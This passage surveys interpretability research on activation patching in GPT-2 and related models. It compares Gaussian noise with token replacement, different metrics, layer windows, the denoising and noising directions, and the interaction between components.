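To find out what was still missing, they marked the tokens in individual texts where the patched model's loss differed from the original's. The patched model did worse on words such as "Bat", from the surname "Batiste", when they had already appeared in the text. This suggested that one of the two induction heads, 1.5, also follows a cruder rule, which they called parroting. Under this rule, a word that has appeared once is likely to appear again, whatever came before it. Adding the paths that parroting needs brought the proportion explained to 73.5%, leaving about a quarter of the effect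 unexplained in a model with only 16 heads.

#### Testing a narrower claim in GPT-2

A second experiment showed that the choice of counterfactual input changes which heads seem important. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave GPT-2 small prompts of the form "The organization estimates that 20-", with numbers from 0 to 100. The model usually continues with a larger number, and they wanted to know which heads use the first number's value. They compared adding Gaussian noise to the number with replacing it with another number.

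Heads 5.6 and 6.1 appeared to matter when their input was corrupted with noise, which lowered the probability that the model would continue with any number at all from 88.1% to 82.5% and 83.9% respectively. When a different number was used instead of noise, the probability stayed at about 88% for both heads. These heads probably help the model recognise that it has just read a number, but do little to track which number it was. Replacing one number with another tests only the tracking, so it picked out fewer heads. This method was also expected to keep activations closer to their normal range, but the paper noted that without knowing the true mechanism, nobody could say for certain which method's map was more accurate.

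A high proportion explained shows that the chosen paths are sufficient on the inputs tested, but not that they are complete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a behaviour decided by the majority vote of several identical components. Any set that contains a majority of them explains the behaviour fully, and because the method ranks hypotheses with fewer paths higher, a set with only a majority ranks above the set of all the components. The backup heads had posed the same problem for faithfulness.

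Researchers had built most of these hypotheses by hand, from attention patterns and their own expectations. On the number prompts, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also tried adding heads automatically, in order of their individual effects. Two heads recovered 72.8% of the loss, and eight of the model's 144 recovered 98.0%. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues expected more advanced search methods to do better. Other researchers were already automating the search for circuits in 2023.

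## The 2023 audit of corruption methods and metrics

By 2023, researchers had used patching to study stereotypes, grammar, facts and several circuits, but they had no agreed way to corrupt a prompt or score a patch. Meng and colleagues had tested whether causal tracing depended on the form of the corruption, but only with other kinds of random noise. If changing the corruption or metric changed which components seemed important, some published findings might reflect the experimenter's choices as much as the model. In September 2023, Zhang and Nanda released what they believed was the first systematic study of this problem. Fred Zhang, of UC Berkeley, did the work as an intern at Google, and the paper appeared at ICLR in 2024.

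### What the audit varied

Zhang and Nanda ran patching experiments on previously studied tasks and varied the choices on which the earlier studies had differed. They corrupted prompts with Gaussian noising or symmetric token replacement, and scored patches by the probability of the right answer, the logit difference or the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For factual recall, they also compared restoring MLP layers one at a time with restoring a window of adjacent layers at once. All the experiments used denoising.

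| Task | Model | Example | Token replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | GPT-2 XL, with checks on GPT-2 large and GPT-J | "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" | "Eiffel Tower" becomes "Kinkakuji Temple" |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" | The second "John" becomes "Mary" |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" | "45" becomes "01" |
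| Docstring | A four-layer attention-only model | A Python function with half-finished documentation, where the model must name the next parameter | The parameter gets a random name |
| Arithmetic | GPT-J | Two solved sums and an unsolved one | The unsolved sum gets new numbers |

The factual recall tests used 145 pairs of prompts from Meng and colleagues' datasets. The prompts in each pair had the same number of tokens but different answers, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" and "Don Shula professionally plays the sport of". Each prompt served once as the clean prompt and once as the corrupted one, so the corrupted prompts were as ordinary as the clean ones. GPT-2 XL gave the right answer an average probability of 49.0%, with an average logit difference of 6.85. For the noisy runs, the logit difference compared the right answer with the answer to the other prompt in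 the pair.

The 2023 audit counted an attention head as detected if its patching effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean effect. This rule avoids judging plots by eye and makes methods easy to compare, but it treats a head that narrowly misses the threshold the same as a head with no effect. The threshold also depends on the other heads, since a few very large effects increase the standard deviation and can cause heads with moderate effects to be missed.

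### Noise and token replacement disagree

The first comparison tested the best-known result of causal tracing, that factual recall is concentrated in the middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject's name. Zhang and Nanda restored five adjacent MLP layers at a time at that token in GPT-2 XL. The effects peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak almost disappeared with token replacement, whichever metric they used. Across several window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with token replacement. The same disparity appeared in GPT-2 large.

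When the metric is the normalised logit difference, the disagreement between token replacement and noise means that the layers' contributions interact, or that noise does something besides erase the subject. A difference in scale cannot explain it. Each prompt in a pair served as both the clean and the corrupted prompt, so token replacement gave the corrupted runs an average logit difference of −6.85, against 6.85 for the clean runs, leaving a difference of 13.7 to restore. If noise simply erased the subject, the corrupted logit difference would be about 0, leaving only 6.85 to restore. If the layers' contributions also simply added up, a patch would have twice the effect under token replacement, because it would remove a push towards the wrong answer as well as add one towards the right answer, and the two methods would give the same normalised effect.

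Token replacement sometimes produces a sharper peak than noise does. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, its effects were up to four times as concentrated, while on multiplication the two methods nearly agreed. A researcher therefore could not have corrected the 2022 maps by assuming that noise exaggerates every peak by the same amount. Partly because the results varied in this way, Zhang and Nanda did not conclude that the peaks under noise were illusory.

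#### Which heads each method finds

For the indirect-object task, Zhang and Nanda corrupted only the second mention of the subject. Token replacement turned the example in the table into "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", an ordinary prompt with the answer "John". They then restored each of the 144 attention heads in turn, at all positions, and averaged over 500 prompts. These are the heads they detected:

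| Corruption | Metric | Heads that help | Heads that hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Token replacement | Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
| Token replacement | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | Logit difference | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | Probability | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |
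| Noise | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |

Every head detected under either corruption belongs to the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found. But no combination of corruption method and metric detected more than 8 of the circuit's 26 heads, and all missed 9.6 and 10.0, two of the three Name Mover Heads. Zhang and Nanda took this as a sign that the original discovery had needed both path patching and extensive manual work.

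They stress that the two corruptions detected different heads under every metric. The lists differ by only one head, 3.0, under the logit difference, but by five under probability.

The greater-than task, with 300 prompts, gave messier results. Using the logit difference and token replacement, Zhang and Nanda detected heads 6.9, 7.10, 8.11, 9.1 and 10.4. More elaborate searches had also found the first four. Using noise, they detected 0.9, 7.10, 8.10, 9.1 and 10.4 as helpful, and three others as harmful. They describe the heads found by the two methods as mostly disjoint, but this is too strong for this metric, since three of the five helpful heads are the same. However, the plots for noise showed little localisation, while those for token replacement were easy to read.

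In the noisy runs, head 6.1 was harmful as measured by logit difference but helpful as measured by probability and KL divergence. With token replacement, it did not stand out. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had already found that 6.1 seems to help GPT-2 small detect that it has just processed a number, but does little to track which number. Such a head could raise the total probability of all later years, and so score well on the probability metric, without favouring later years over earlier ones.

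On the docstring task, heads 3.0 and 3.6 stood out at the last position under every corruption and metric. Earlier work had identified them as the heads that move the answer there. The weaker detections varied; with the logit difference, token replacement detected four heads at the last position, while noise detected seven helpful and four harmful ones.

### Signs that noise disrupts the mechanism

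Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise gave different results from token replacement because noise gives the model inputs unlike any in its training data. They looked for evidence in the indirect-object circuit, where they knew what several heads normally do.

Head 0.10 is a Duplicate Token Head. On clean prompts it attends from the second "John" to the first, which helps the model detect the repetition, but the table listed it as harmful in the noisy runs. Its effect was negative even when measured by logit difference, though too small to count as a detection. Zhang and Nanda found that its usual attention pattern had largely disappeared under noise. Because the head is in the first layer and reads the noisy embedding directly, they suggested that noise disturbs early heads the most.

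They next examined the Name Mover Heads, which copy the name they attend to into the output. On clean prompts, these heads gave the indirect object an average attention of 0.58. Token replacement swaps the roles of the two names, and the heads' attention switched too, as it should on a valid sentence with the opposite answer. With noise on the second "John", the heads split their attention, giving 0.26 to "Mary" and 0.21 to the first "John".

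Divided attention alone is weak evidence of a broken mechanism. An intact circuit could still divide its attention between the names if the noise removed only the information about which one was repeated. However, the two names' shares of attention add up to 0.47, less than Mary alone received on clean prompts, so some attention had moved from the names to other tokens. Losing the information about repetition would not obviously cause that.

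In a second test, Zhang and Nanda restored the clean values of the S-Inhibition Heads in the corrupted runs. These heads normally steer the Name Movers away from the repeated name. In runs corrupted by token replacement, the normalised logit difference recovered fully, to 1.04, and the Name Movers' attention returned nearly to normal. The logit difference reached only 0.49 in runs corrupted with noise, and the attention pattern did not recover.

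This test is more convincing because the Name Movers still failed after receiving the signal that normally steers them. Zhang and Nanda speculated that noise sends other corrupted information to the Name Movers, which the patch can't remove. They call the evidence tentative, and it comes from one circuit in one small model. The test shows how noise can distort a patching result, but it doesn't measure how much of the layer 16 peak in GPT-2 XL comes from such distortion.

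### Why probability hides harmful heads

In the table above, probability missed the Negative Name Mover Head 11.10 even with token replacement, which adds no noise, although the logit difference and KL divergence both detected it. Zhang and Nanda traced the miss to the metric's floor at zero.

Token replacement makes "John" the right answer, so the corrupted run gives "Mary" an average probability of only 0.03. A patch can't lower a probability below 0, so the most harmful head imaginable would have this effect:

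0 − 0.03 = −0.03

The patching effects of all the heads had a mean of 0.003 and a standard deviation of 0.015, which put the threshold for detecting a harmful head at:

0.003 − 2 × 0.015 = −0.027

To be detected, a head therefore had to remove about nine-tenths of the small probability that remained. Head 11.10, with an effect of −0.022, was not detected. With noise, the corrupted run still gave "Mary" a probability of 0.13, which could fall further, and both Negative Name Movers were detected using the probability metric.

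The floor affects only harmful heads. Head 11.10 lowered the average probability of "Mary" from 0.03 to 0.008. If these averages came from a single prompt, the drop would correspond to reducing the logit for "Mary" by about 1.3 with the other logits unchanged. A helpful head that raised the logit by the same amount would increase the probability from 0.03 to about 0.106. This effect of +0.076 would be more than twice the upper threshold of 0.033, so the rule would easily detect the helpful head but miss an equally strong harmful one.

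Zhang and Nanda confirmed the argument with a more severe corruption from Wang and colleagues, which replaces all three names with unrelated ones. This corruption lowered the probability of the original answer to 0.0005 in the corrupted run. As predicted, they detected neither Negative Name Mover using probability, but still detected both using the logit difference.

The case against probability as a metric depends on the direction of the patch. In a noising experiment, the unpatched run uses the clean prompt, for which the average probability of the right answer was 0.48. Disrupting a harmful head should raise that probability, and 0.48 leaves plenty of room for an increase. Zhang and Nanda tested only denoising, so their case is strongest there.

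#### Probability also sharpens the map

The choice of metric also affected where factual recall appeared to occur in the model. Zhang and Nanda restored windows of five MLP layers at every token of the prompt, summed the effects over all layers, and divided the total for the last subject token by the total for the middle subject tokens.

| Corruption | Ratio with probability | Ratio with logit difference |
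|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

Meng and colleagues had corrupted the subject tokens with noise and measured the effect on probability. In the audit, this combination gives a ratio of 1.74 between the total effect of the last subject token and that of the middle ones. When the metric is logit difference instead, the last subject token has less total effect than the middle ones. The ratio is highest when token replacement is used with probability, so noise did not create the emphasis on the last token. The two metrics differed in the same way on GPT-J.

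Probability produces sharper contrasts because it grows roughly exponentially with the logit when it is low. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 1% in the corrupted run, and that one patch raises its logit by 1 and another by 3. The first patch raises the probability by 1.7 percentage points and the second by 15.9, so the second has three times the effect in logits but more than nine times the effect in probability. Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point with an example in which adding 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 or by 40 percentage points, depending on the starting value.

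A metric that divides by a probability can distort the map even more. For arithmetic, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan had devised a score that includes the relative change in the right answer's probability:

[P(patched) − P(corrupted)] / P(corrupted)

When Zhang and Nanda used this score with token replacement, they reproduced the extremely pronounced peak that Stolfo and colleagues had reported. They found that the peak was exaggerated because the score divides by the corrupted probability, which was small. For instance, a rise from 0.001 to 0.011 scores 10, while the same rise from 0.1 to 0.11 scores 0.1. With noise, the corrupted probability was usually larger, so the exaggeration was much smaller.

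### Restoring several layers at once

Meng and colleagues had restored ten MLP layers together because single layers had little effect. To measure what the window itself contributes, Zhang and Nanda restored each MLP layer separately at the last subject token, then summed the effects within each window. For a window of five layers centred on layer 4, for example, they added the separate effects of layers 2 to 6.

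With noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, as in the 2022 experiments, patching several layers together produced a higher peak than summing the effects of patching each layer separately. The peak was 1.40 times as high for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. With other corruptions and metrics, the joint peak was typically at least 20% higher. Restoring one layer at a time produced only a weak peak near layer 15, or none.

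Zhang and Nanda offered two explanations. The first is that when a researcher restores only one MLP layer, the next layers still read a mostly corrupted residual stream and add more wrong information to it. A joint patch also overwrites the outputs of those layers, so it blocks that information. The second is that several layers may work together on a step that none can perform alone, such as a large boost to the right answer. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026), Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues proved that, for noising, a joint effect equals the sum of the separate effects plus terms for the interactions among the patched components.

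The probability scale can also create such a gap without any interaction in the logits. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 10% in the corrupted run and each of five layers independently adds 0.3 to its logit. Each patch alone raises the probability by about 3.0 percentage points, for a sum of 15.2. Patching all five together adds 1.5 to the logit and raises the probability by 23.2 points, or 1.53 times the sum. This hypothetical ratio is within the range that Zhang and Nanda observed. The probability scale can't be the whole explanation, though, because their comparison also covered the logit difference.

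Patching a window of layers together can make an effect look more local than it is. Plots usually assign the joint effect to the layer at the centre of the window, so a peak at layer 17 may seem to come from that layer alone even when it depends on ten layers together.

### Which tokens to corrupt

All the indirect-object results so far came from corrupting the second mention of the subject. Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment but corrupted the first two names instead, either by adding noise or by replacing them with unrelated names.

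The detected heads only partly overlapped with those from the earlier experiment. Five of the six combinations of corruption and metric now detected all three Name Movers, including the two that every combination had missed before. Token replacement scored by probability detected only 9.9. No combination detected any S-Inhibition Heads, which had previously been among the most consistently detected.

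The logit difference also detected both Negative Name Movers under either corruption. Probability and KL divergence detected neither, so KL divergence can also miss harmful heads, though it had found both when the second "John" was corrupted.

The two experiments trace different information. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" keeps the first two names but reverses which one is the answer, so patching finds heads that help select a name. Changing the first two names removes the original names, so patching finds heads that copy them to the output. Neither experiment gives the correct list of heads on its own. With token replacement and the logit difference, the two experiments together detect 9 of the circuit's 26 heads.

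### The recommendations

Zhang and Nanda turned these findings into advice for later experiments, with conditions on most of it.

| Choice | Recommendation | Exception or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption | Use symmetric token replacement | Consider noise if no similar tokens exist or the prompts can't be aligned |
| Metric | Use the logit difference and generally avoid probability | KL divergence is also reasonable for finding circuits |
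| Layers | Restore one layer at a time first | Use a window only if single layers have small effects, and interpret the result as the joint effect of the whole window |
| Tokens | Try corrupting different tokens | This applies where a prompt has several key tokens |

They favour the logit difference partly because it ignores heads that make all names more likely, which KL divergence does not.

When patching is measured by logit difference, damage to the model can look like partial restoration. The risk is greater with token replacement because the corrupted run usually favours the wrong answer. With mirror-image prompts, a patch that gave both answers the same logit would receive a normalised score of 0.5. If the corruption were instead noise that simply erased the subject, the same damage would score about 0. Zhang and Nanda's recommended combination of token replacement and logit difference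 is therefore particularly prone to this false positive.

In 2024, Heimersheim and Nanda softened the advice on metrics. They recommend computing several, since each takes little computation once the model has run, and treating agreement among them as stronger evidence than any single score. They also consider the log probability of the right answer a broadly good metric. It has no floor at zero, but it rises little once that answer becomes the model's top choice. They argue that the choice of metric matters less when a researcher is confirming a finished circuit than when searching for its parts.

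They also extended the advice on tokens by listing corruptions for the indirect-object task that trace different properties, such as the names themselves, the position of the indirect object, or whether a name is repeated. They recommended narrow changes for exploring what each component tracks and a wide range of changes for testing a complete circuit.

### Limits and later tests

Zhang and Nanda studied only decoder-only language models with up to 6 billion parameters, and left larger models and other architectures to later work. They did not compare denoising with noising, and they asked for further tests of their explanation for the effects of noise. They also could not establish which map of factual recall was correct, because nobody had an independent account of how GPT-2 XL recalls facts. Later replications of the original map don't necessarily resolve this. For example, Park and Jo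 found the early MLP site in four newer models in 2026, but they still used noise of three standard deviations.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial replication on an 8-billion-parameter model. Its developers had trained it to switch from English to French after a trigger of nine Latin tokens. Kulumba and colleagues replaced the trigger's embeddings with random noise, which is more drastic than adding noise to them. In 6 of the 10 cases they inspected, the model then sometimes produced broken text, such as repeated characters or code fragments, instead of English.

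The audit repeated its main measurements on 30 prompts, using the embeddings of common English words instead of noise. At the three later layers compared, the two corruptions agreed to within about 3 percentage points. At layer 3, restoring the last position recovered 1% of the effect with noise and 47% with ordinary words. The audit suggests that noise damaged the other trigger positions so badly that the heads in the next few layers could not use the restored state. Elsewhere it describes noise as inflating estimates for early layers, but at layer 3 noise lowered the estimate. Despite this difference, the audit's broad account of the circuit held under both corruptions.

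Noise corruption can fail more completely in models that don't process language. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applied patching to a network that classifies jets, the sprays of particles produced in high-energy collisions. At every noise level from 0.05 to 2 standard deviations, the noise pushed the network so strongly towards one class that the gap between the clean and corrupted runs had the opposite sign from the gap under other corruptions. Normalised scores divide by this gap, so the noise results were not comparable with those from other corruptions.

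Token replacement also has critics. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) raises the same concern about noise but objects to relying on paired prompts. Good pairs need nearly identical tokens in matching positions, and for some behaviours they may be difficult or impossible to construct. Choosing them also takes ingenuity and subjective judgement, and the replacement can leak information because it depends on the original prompt. Vaidyanathan and colleagues later found that token replacement can also hide heads whose effects depend on the rest of the circuit.

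*Optimal ablation for interpretability* replaces the subject's embeddings with a constant learned from data instead of adding noise to them. On held-out facts, GPT-2 XL gave the right answer an average probability of 30.6% on clean prompts, 12.3% with noise and 8.7% with the constant, so the constant removed more of what the model needed. Restoring most components had a small positive effect under noise, but under the constant a few components had large effects and most had little or none. One of the large effects came from restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token, which recovered 42.6% of the probability lost with the constant.

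Some of these large effects are unsurprising, because the constant is trained to maximise what a restored component can recover. The training less easily explains why most components still had almost no effect. The method also needs enough examples to learn from, and a constant doesn't supply a natural wrong answer for the logit difference. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* acknowledges that, among the older methods, paired prompts may be the best measure of a component's importance when a researcher can construct them well.

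## Direction of the patch and interaction between components

Zhang and Nanda tested only denoising, so they did not establish whether noising would identify the same components. Earlier researchers had used both directions, usually without comparing them. Meng and colleagues used denoising, restoring clean activations in a corrupted run, while Vig and colleagues and Wang and colleagues used noising, writing altered activations into a run on the original prompt. Between 2023 and 2026, researchers worked out that the two directions are different experiments, and that the gap between their results measures how much a component's effect depends on the rest of the model.

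### Sufficient and necessary activations

Heimersheim and Janiak (2023) used noising in *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer* and remarked that denoising was the common choice. In *Attribution Patching*, published the same year, Nanda explained why the choice matters. The post mainly introduced a faster approximation to patching, but it also discussed at length what patching can show. Nanda republished part of that discussion in June 2023 as *How to Think About Activation Patching*.

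Nanda treated denoising as a test of sufficiency and noising as a test of necessity, and he called sufficiency "much stronger evidence than just mattering". A noising patch can lower performance for uninteresting reasons, such as pushing the model into a state it doesn't normally enter.

He also pointed out that the difference is hard to see when the two prompts are symmetric. If the second "John" becomes "Mary", the model still identifies an indirect object, so a researcher could swap the labels "clean" and "corrupted" without changing much. The contrast is clearer when the corrupted prompt names three different people, because the model then has no repeated name to detect.

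Redundancy affects the two patching directions differently. Nanda distinguished parallel redundancy, in which several heads carry the same information at the same time, from serial redundancy, in which a later head changes its behaviour when an earlier one fails, as the backup heads do in the indirect-object circuit. He thought parallel redundancy was easy to reason about, but had no good answer for serial redundancy, where the measured effect of a patch includes the later head's response to it.

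### AND and OR gates

Heimersheim and Nanda shared a first version of their guide with trainee researchers in July 2023 and published it in April 2024. The guide illustrates the asymmetry with an imaginary circuit of three components, in which A and B feed into C and only C connects to the output. Each component has the value 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. The table shows how patching A alone affects C.

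| Gate | Patch to A | A and B after the patch | C before | C after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | Noising | 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C = A AND B | Denoising | 1 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C = A OR B | Noising | 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C = A OR B | Denoising | 1 and 0 | 0 | 1 |

The results for B are the same by symmetry, and patching C itself changes the output in all four cases. A researcher who patches one component at a time will therefore find the whole AND gate with noising but only C with denoising. For the OR gate, denoising reveals all three components and noising reveals only C. (The guide's paragraph on noising an OR gate twice has the word "denoising" where the argument requires "noising".)

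Heimersheim and Nanda suggest that AND gates correspond to serial dependence, such as a later head that relies on an earlier one, and OR gates to redundant heads. However, if component B depends only on component A, patching A works in both directions, because the model recomputes B from the patched value. Denoising A fails only when B also needs another input that the patch leaves corrupted.

### The "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit

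Their second imaginary circuit has this structure and completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. An attention head in the first layer copies the embedding of "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer then responds to the combination of the two words and raises the logit for "Prize". Nothing else in the model matters. The corrupted prompts are random English words.

Noising shows that the head, the neuron and both embeddings are necessary. Denoising one component at a time identifies only the neuron. Restoring the head's output supplies "Nobel" but leaves a random word in place of "Peace", and restoring the embedding of "Peace" leaves "Nobel" missing. The neuron's clean value is enough because the model computed it in a run where both words were present. In general, a restored activation includes the effects of the earlier components that fed into it, so a successful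 denoising patch doesn't show that those components are unimportant.

Narrower corruptions can separate the two inputs. If the corrupted prompt keeps "Peace" and replaces only "Nobel", restoring the head should be enough to bring back "Prize", since the other input is already in place. Path patching can also separate them. Restoring both the path from "Nobel" to the head and the path from "Peace" to the neuron in the same run brings back "Prize". With noising, the researcher can corrupt every path except those two and the path from the head to the neuron.

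Denoising can restore the output by patching only a cross-section of the circuit, while noising preserves the output only if it leaves the full circuit intact. A discussion below the online version of Heimersheim and Nanda's guide gives an example. A feeds B, which feeds C; D feeds E, which feeds F; and the output needs both C and F. Restoring B and E is sufficient, although the circuit has six parts.

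### Choosing experiments, prompts and metrics

Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish exploratory patching, which looks for candidate components, from confirmatory patching, which tests a finished hypothesis. An exploratory experiment usually patches one component at a time across the whole model. In a confirmatory experiment, the researcher noises everything outside the proposed circuit at once and checks that the behaviour survives.

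Their advice to explore with narrow changes to the prompt and confirm with wide ones is based partly on how sensitive denoising and noising are. Denoising tends to have low sensitivity, because restoring one component may not make up for everything that is still corrupted, while noising tends to have high sensitivity, because many kinds of damage can break a behaviour. Small differences between the prompts reduce both problems.

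Their guide lists what different corruptions of one prompt would trace. The clean prompt is "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", and the table shows only the names in each corrupted prompt.

| Corrupted names | What patching traces |
|---|---|
| Alice and Bob … Alice | The identity of the names |
| John and Mary … Mary | The identity and position of the indirect object |
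| Mary and John … Mary | Its identity but not its position |
| John and Mary … Alice | Whether a name appears twice |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | All of these together |

Heimersheim and Janiak had already worked this way on their Python task, in which the model must name the next function argument in an unfinished description. When they replaced the answer in the function's definition, noising pointed to two heads in the last layer that copy it to the end of the prompt. When they replaced the other arguments in the definition, it pointed to head 1.4, which passed information from one argument to the next token. When they replaced the arguments in the description instead, it pointed to the same head at the end of the prompt, where the head behaved like an induction head. Either of the last two corruptions alone would have revealed only one of head 1.4's two roles.

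Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate how the choice of metric affects results with GPT-2 medium and the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". As they patched later layers, the rank of "Paris" changed abruptly around layer 15. Around layer 17, a modest rise in the logit difference produced a jump in probability. The log probability levelled off after layer 17 and the probability after layer 18. Researchers looking at different curves could disagree about where the answer emerges, even though the curves came from the same patches.

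Rank and accuracy are especially risky metrics for exploration. They register no effect from a component that contributes a lot without changing the top answer, and they attribute the whole effect to whichever small contribution happens to cross the threshold. They are more useful for confirming a circuit, where the question may be only whether the model still answers correctly.

A patch that merely damages the model can raise the logit difference, producing a false positive. Comparing metrics also helps to catch this, because a real restoration should raise the logit or log probability of the right answer as well.

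### Missed causes

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) connected the OR gate to overdetermination, an old problem in philosophy. Most patching studies assume a counterfactual account of causation, under which one event depends on another if it would not have happened without the other. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have shattered it. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so by a simple counterfactual test neither rock broke it.

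If either of two neurons is enough to push a later component close to its maximum, removing only one changes very little. The two neurons may still have different functions. In Mueller's example, one neuron detects geographical terms, another detects political terms, and both help a third predict the names of countries. The first two may look interchangeable on a narrow set of prompts, but more varied prompts would show the difference.

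Backup heads are an example of preemption. If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first, Billy's does nothing, but it would have broken the bottle had Suzy missed. Similarly, ablating a backup head alone may have no effect because the main head is still working. Preemption is easier to discover than overdetermination because a researcher can ablate the components already found and search again, while overdetermination offers no such starting point.

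Mueller also raised a second problem, that dependence need not carry through a chain of steps. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, a component can strongly affect an intermediate step but have little effect on the output, so a search that measures only the output will miss it.

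One example involves Pythia-70M, a small language model that can continue numbered lists. An earlier study had broken its activations into features, which are directions that respond to recognisable properties of the text. The study's circuit included a layer 3 feature that promotes the next item in a sequence but showed no inputs to it, so the feature's origin was unclear. Mueller repeated the search using the feature's activation as the metric instead of the model's output. This revealed features earlier in the model that detect particular numbers, then sequences of numbers, and then increasing sequences. It also found less helpful features, including one for numbers inside citations.

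Mueller recommended using more varied prompts and intervening in both directions, so that a component would count as a cause if removing its activation weakened the behaviour or if injecting the activation where it was absent produced it. This extends Heimersheim and Nanda's advice beyond matched pairs of prompts. Testing every combination of components would be more reliable but is impossible in a large model, so Mueller suggested a greedy search for sets of components.

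Mueller argued that missing a few components can be a problem even when there are many to search, because models may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, so the omissions could be systematic. He also addressed the objection that effects in neural networks are continuous, so partial causes remain visible. He replied that researchers usually apply a threshold to decide which components belong in a circuit, which turns continuous effects back into yes-or-no judgements.

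The paper's own caveat, which is stronger than either objection, is that by mid-2024 researchers had found preemption in large language models but not simultaneous overdetermination. Several causes of the same output often add up, and each then has a measurable effect that a single patch can detect. Even so, an intervention with no visible effect doesn't prove that the altered part has no role, as *Representation in large language models* (2025) also argues.

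#### Searching in both directions

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, followed Mueller's recommendation. They added a third gate, ADDER, in which each input makes its own contribution. They built one circuit by noising and another by denoising, then classified a connection as part of an AND gate if it appeared only in the noising circuit, an OR gate if it appeared only in the denoising circuit, and an ADDER gate if it appeared in both.

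They tested the labels on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small by removing one or two connections into the same component. Removing two did about as much damage as removing one for AND gates, but much more for ADDER gates. Removing one connection to an OR gate did little damage, partly because a connection with a large noising effect would not have been labelled OR. The OR connections into a component almost always came from heads that Wang and colleagues had put in the same class, while AND connections usually came from different classes. This is better evidence for the labels, because the classes are based partly on the heads' attention patterns and weights.

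The classification depends on the sizes of the two circuits. If the noising circuit is much larger, some ADDER connections will appear only there and look like parts of AND gates. Chen and colleagues therefore gave both circuits the same number of connections, which reduces the problem but doesn't guarantee correct labels.

Chen and colleagues also compared combined circuits with noising circuits of the same size on three tasks. Removing the combined circuit did more damage than removing the noising circuit, which suggests that it contained more of the redundant connections. But the two circuits reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well when run alone. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their contribution is mainly theoretical. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) has since adopted the same three gates and pairing of directions.

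### The interaction term

Gates treat each component as either on or off. In June 2026, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, with Mueller among the co-authors, derived a version of the asymmetry for continuous outputs, and they revised the paper that November. Write Y(p, c) for the logit difference when the model reads prompt p while one component has the value it takes on prompt c, with 1 for the clean prompt and 0 for the corrupted one. The two patching effects are:

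denoising effect = Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0)

noising effect = Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0)

Subtracting the first from the second gives the interaction effect:

interaction = Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 1) + Y(0, 0)

It follows that:

noising effect = denoising effect + interaction

This is an identity, so it holds for any model, component and metric. A researcher who has already run one direction needs only one more patched run per component to calculate the interaction. The three gates give these values for component A, if the ADDER gate simply adds A and B:

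| Gate | Y(1, 1) | Y(1, 0) | Y(0, 1) | Y(0, 0) | Noising | Denoising | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| ADDER | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A component with a positive interaction contributes more when the rest of the model is in its clean state, and one with a negative interaction contributes less. In Pearl's example of a patient for whom a drug works only in combination with aspirin, the drug and aspirin act as the inputs to an AND gate.

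The names of these quantities differ between papers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the noising effect the natural indirect effect and the denoising effect the pure indirect effect. If the corrupted prompt corresponds to the untreated patient, Pearl's natural indirect effect is Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0), which Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the pure indirect effect. Vig and colleagues took the term "natural indirect effect" from Pearl, but their untreated case was the original prompt, so the effect they measured was a form of noising.

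Denoising measures a component's effect while the rest of the model is in its corrupted state, although the word "pure" may also suggest an effect that doesn't depend on context. If the researcher swapped the labels of the two prompts, the old noising effect would become the pure one, with its sign reversed. The interaction shows that the component's effect differs between the two contexts, but not which context is the right one to use.

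### When the two directions disagree

How much the direction matters depends on the task and the corruption. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked components by their noising and denoising effects and compared the rankings. For subject-verb agreement, the rank correlation was 0.996, so either direction would have given nearly the same ranking. For the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, it was 0.919 with symmetric token replacement but only 0.509 when the corrupted prompt contained three unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, it fell to 0.15.

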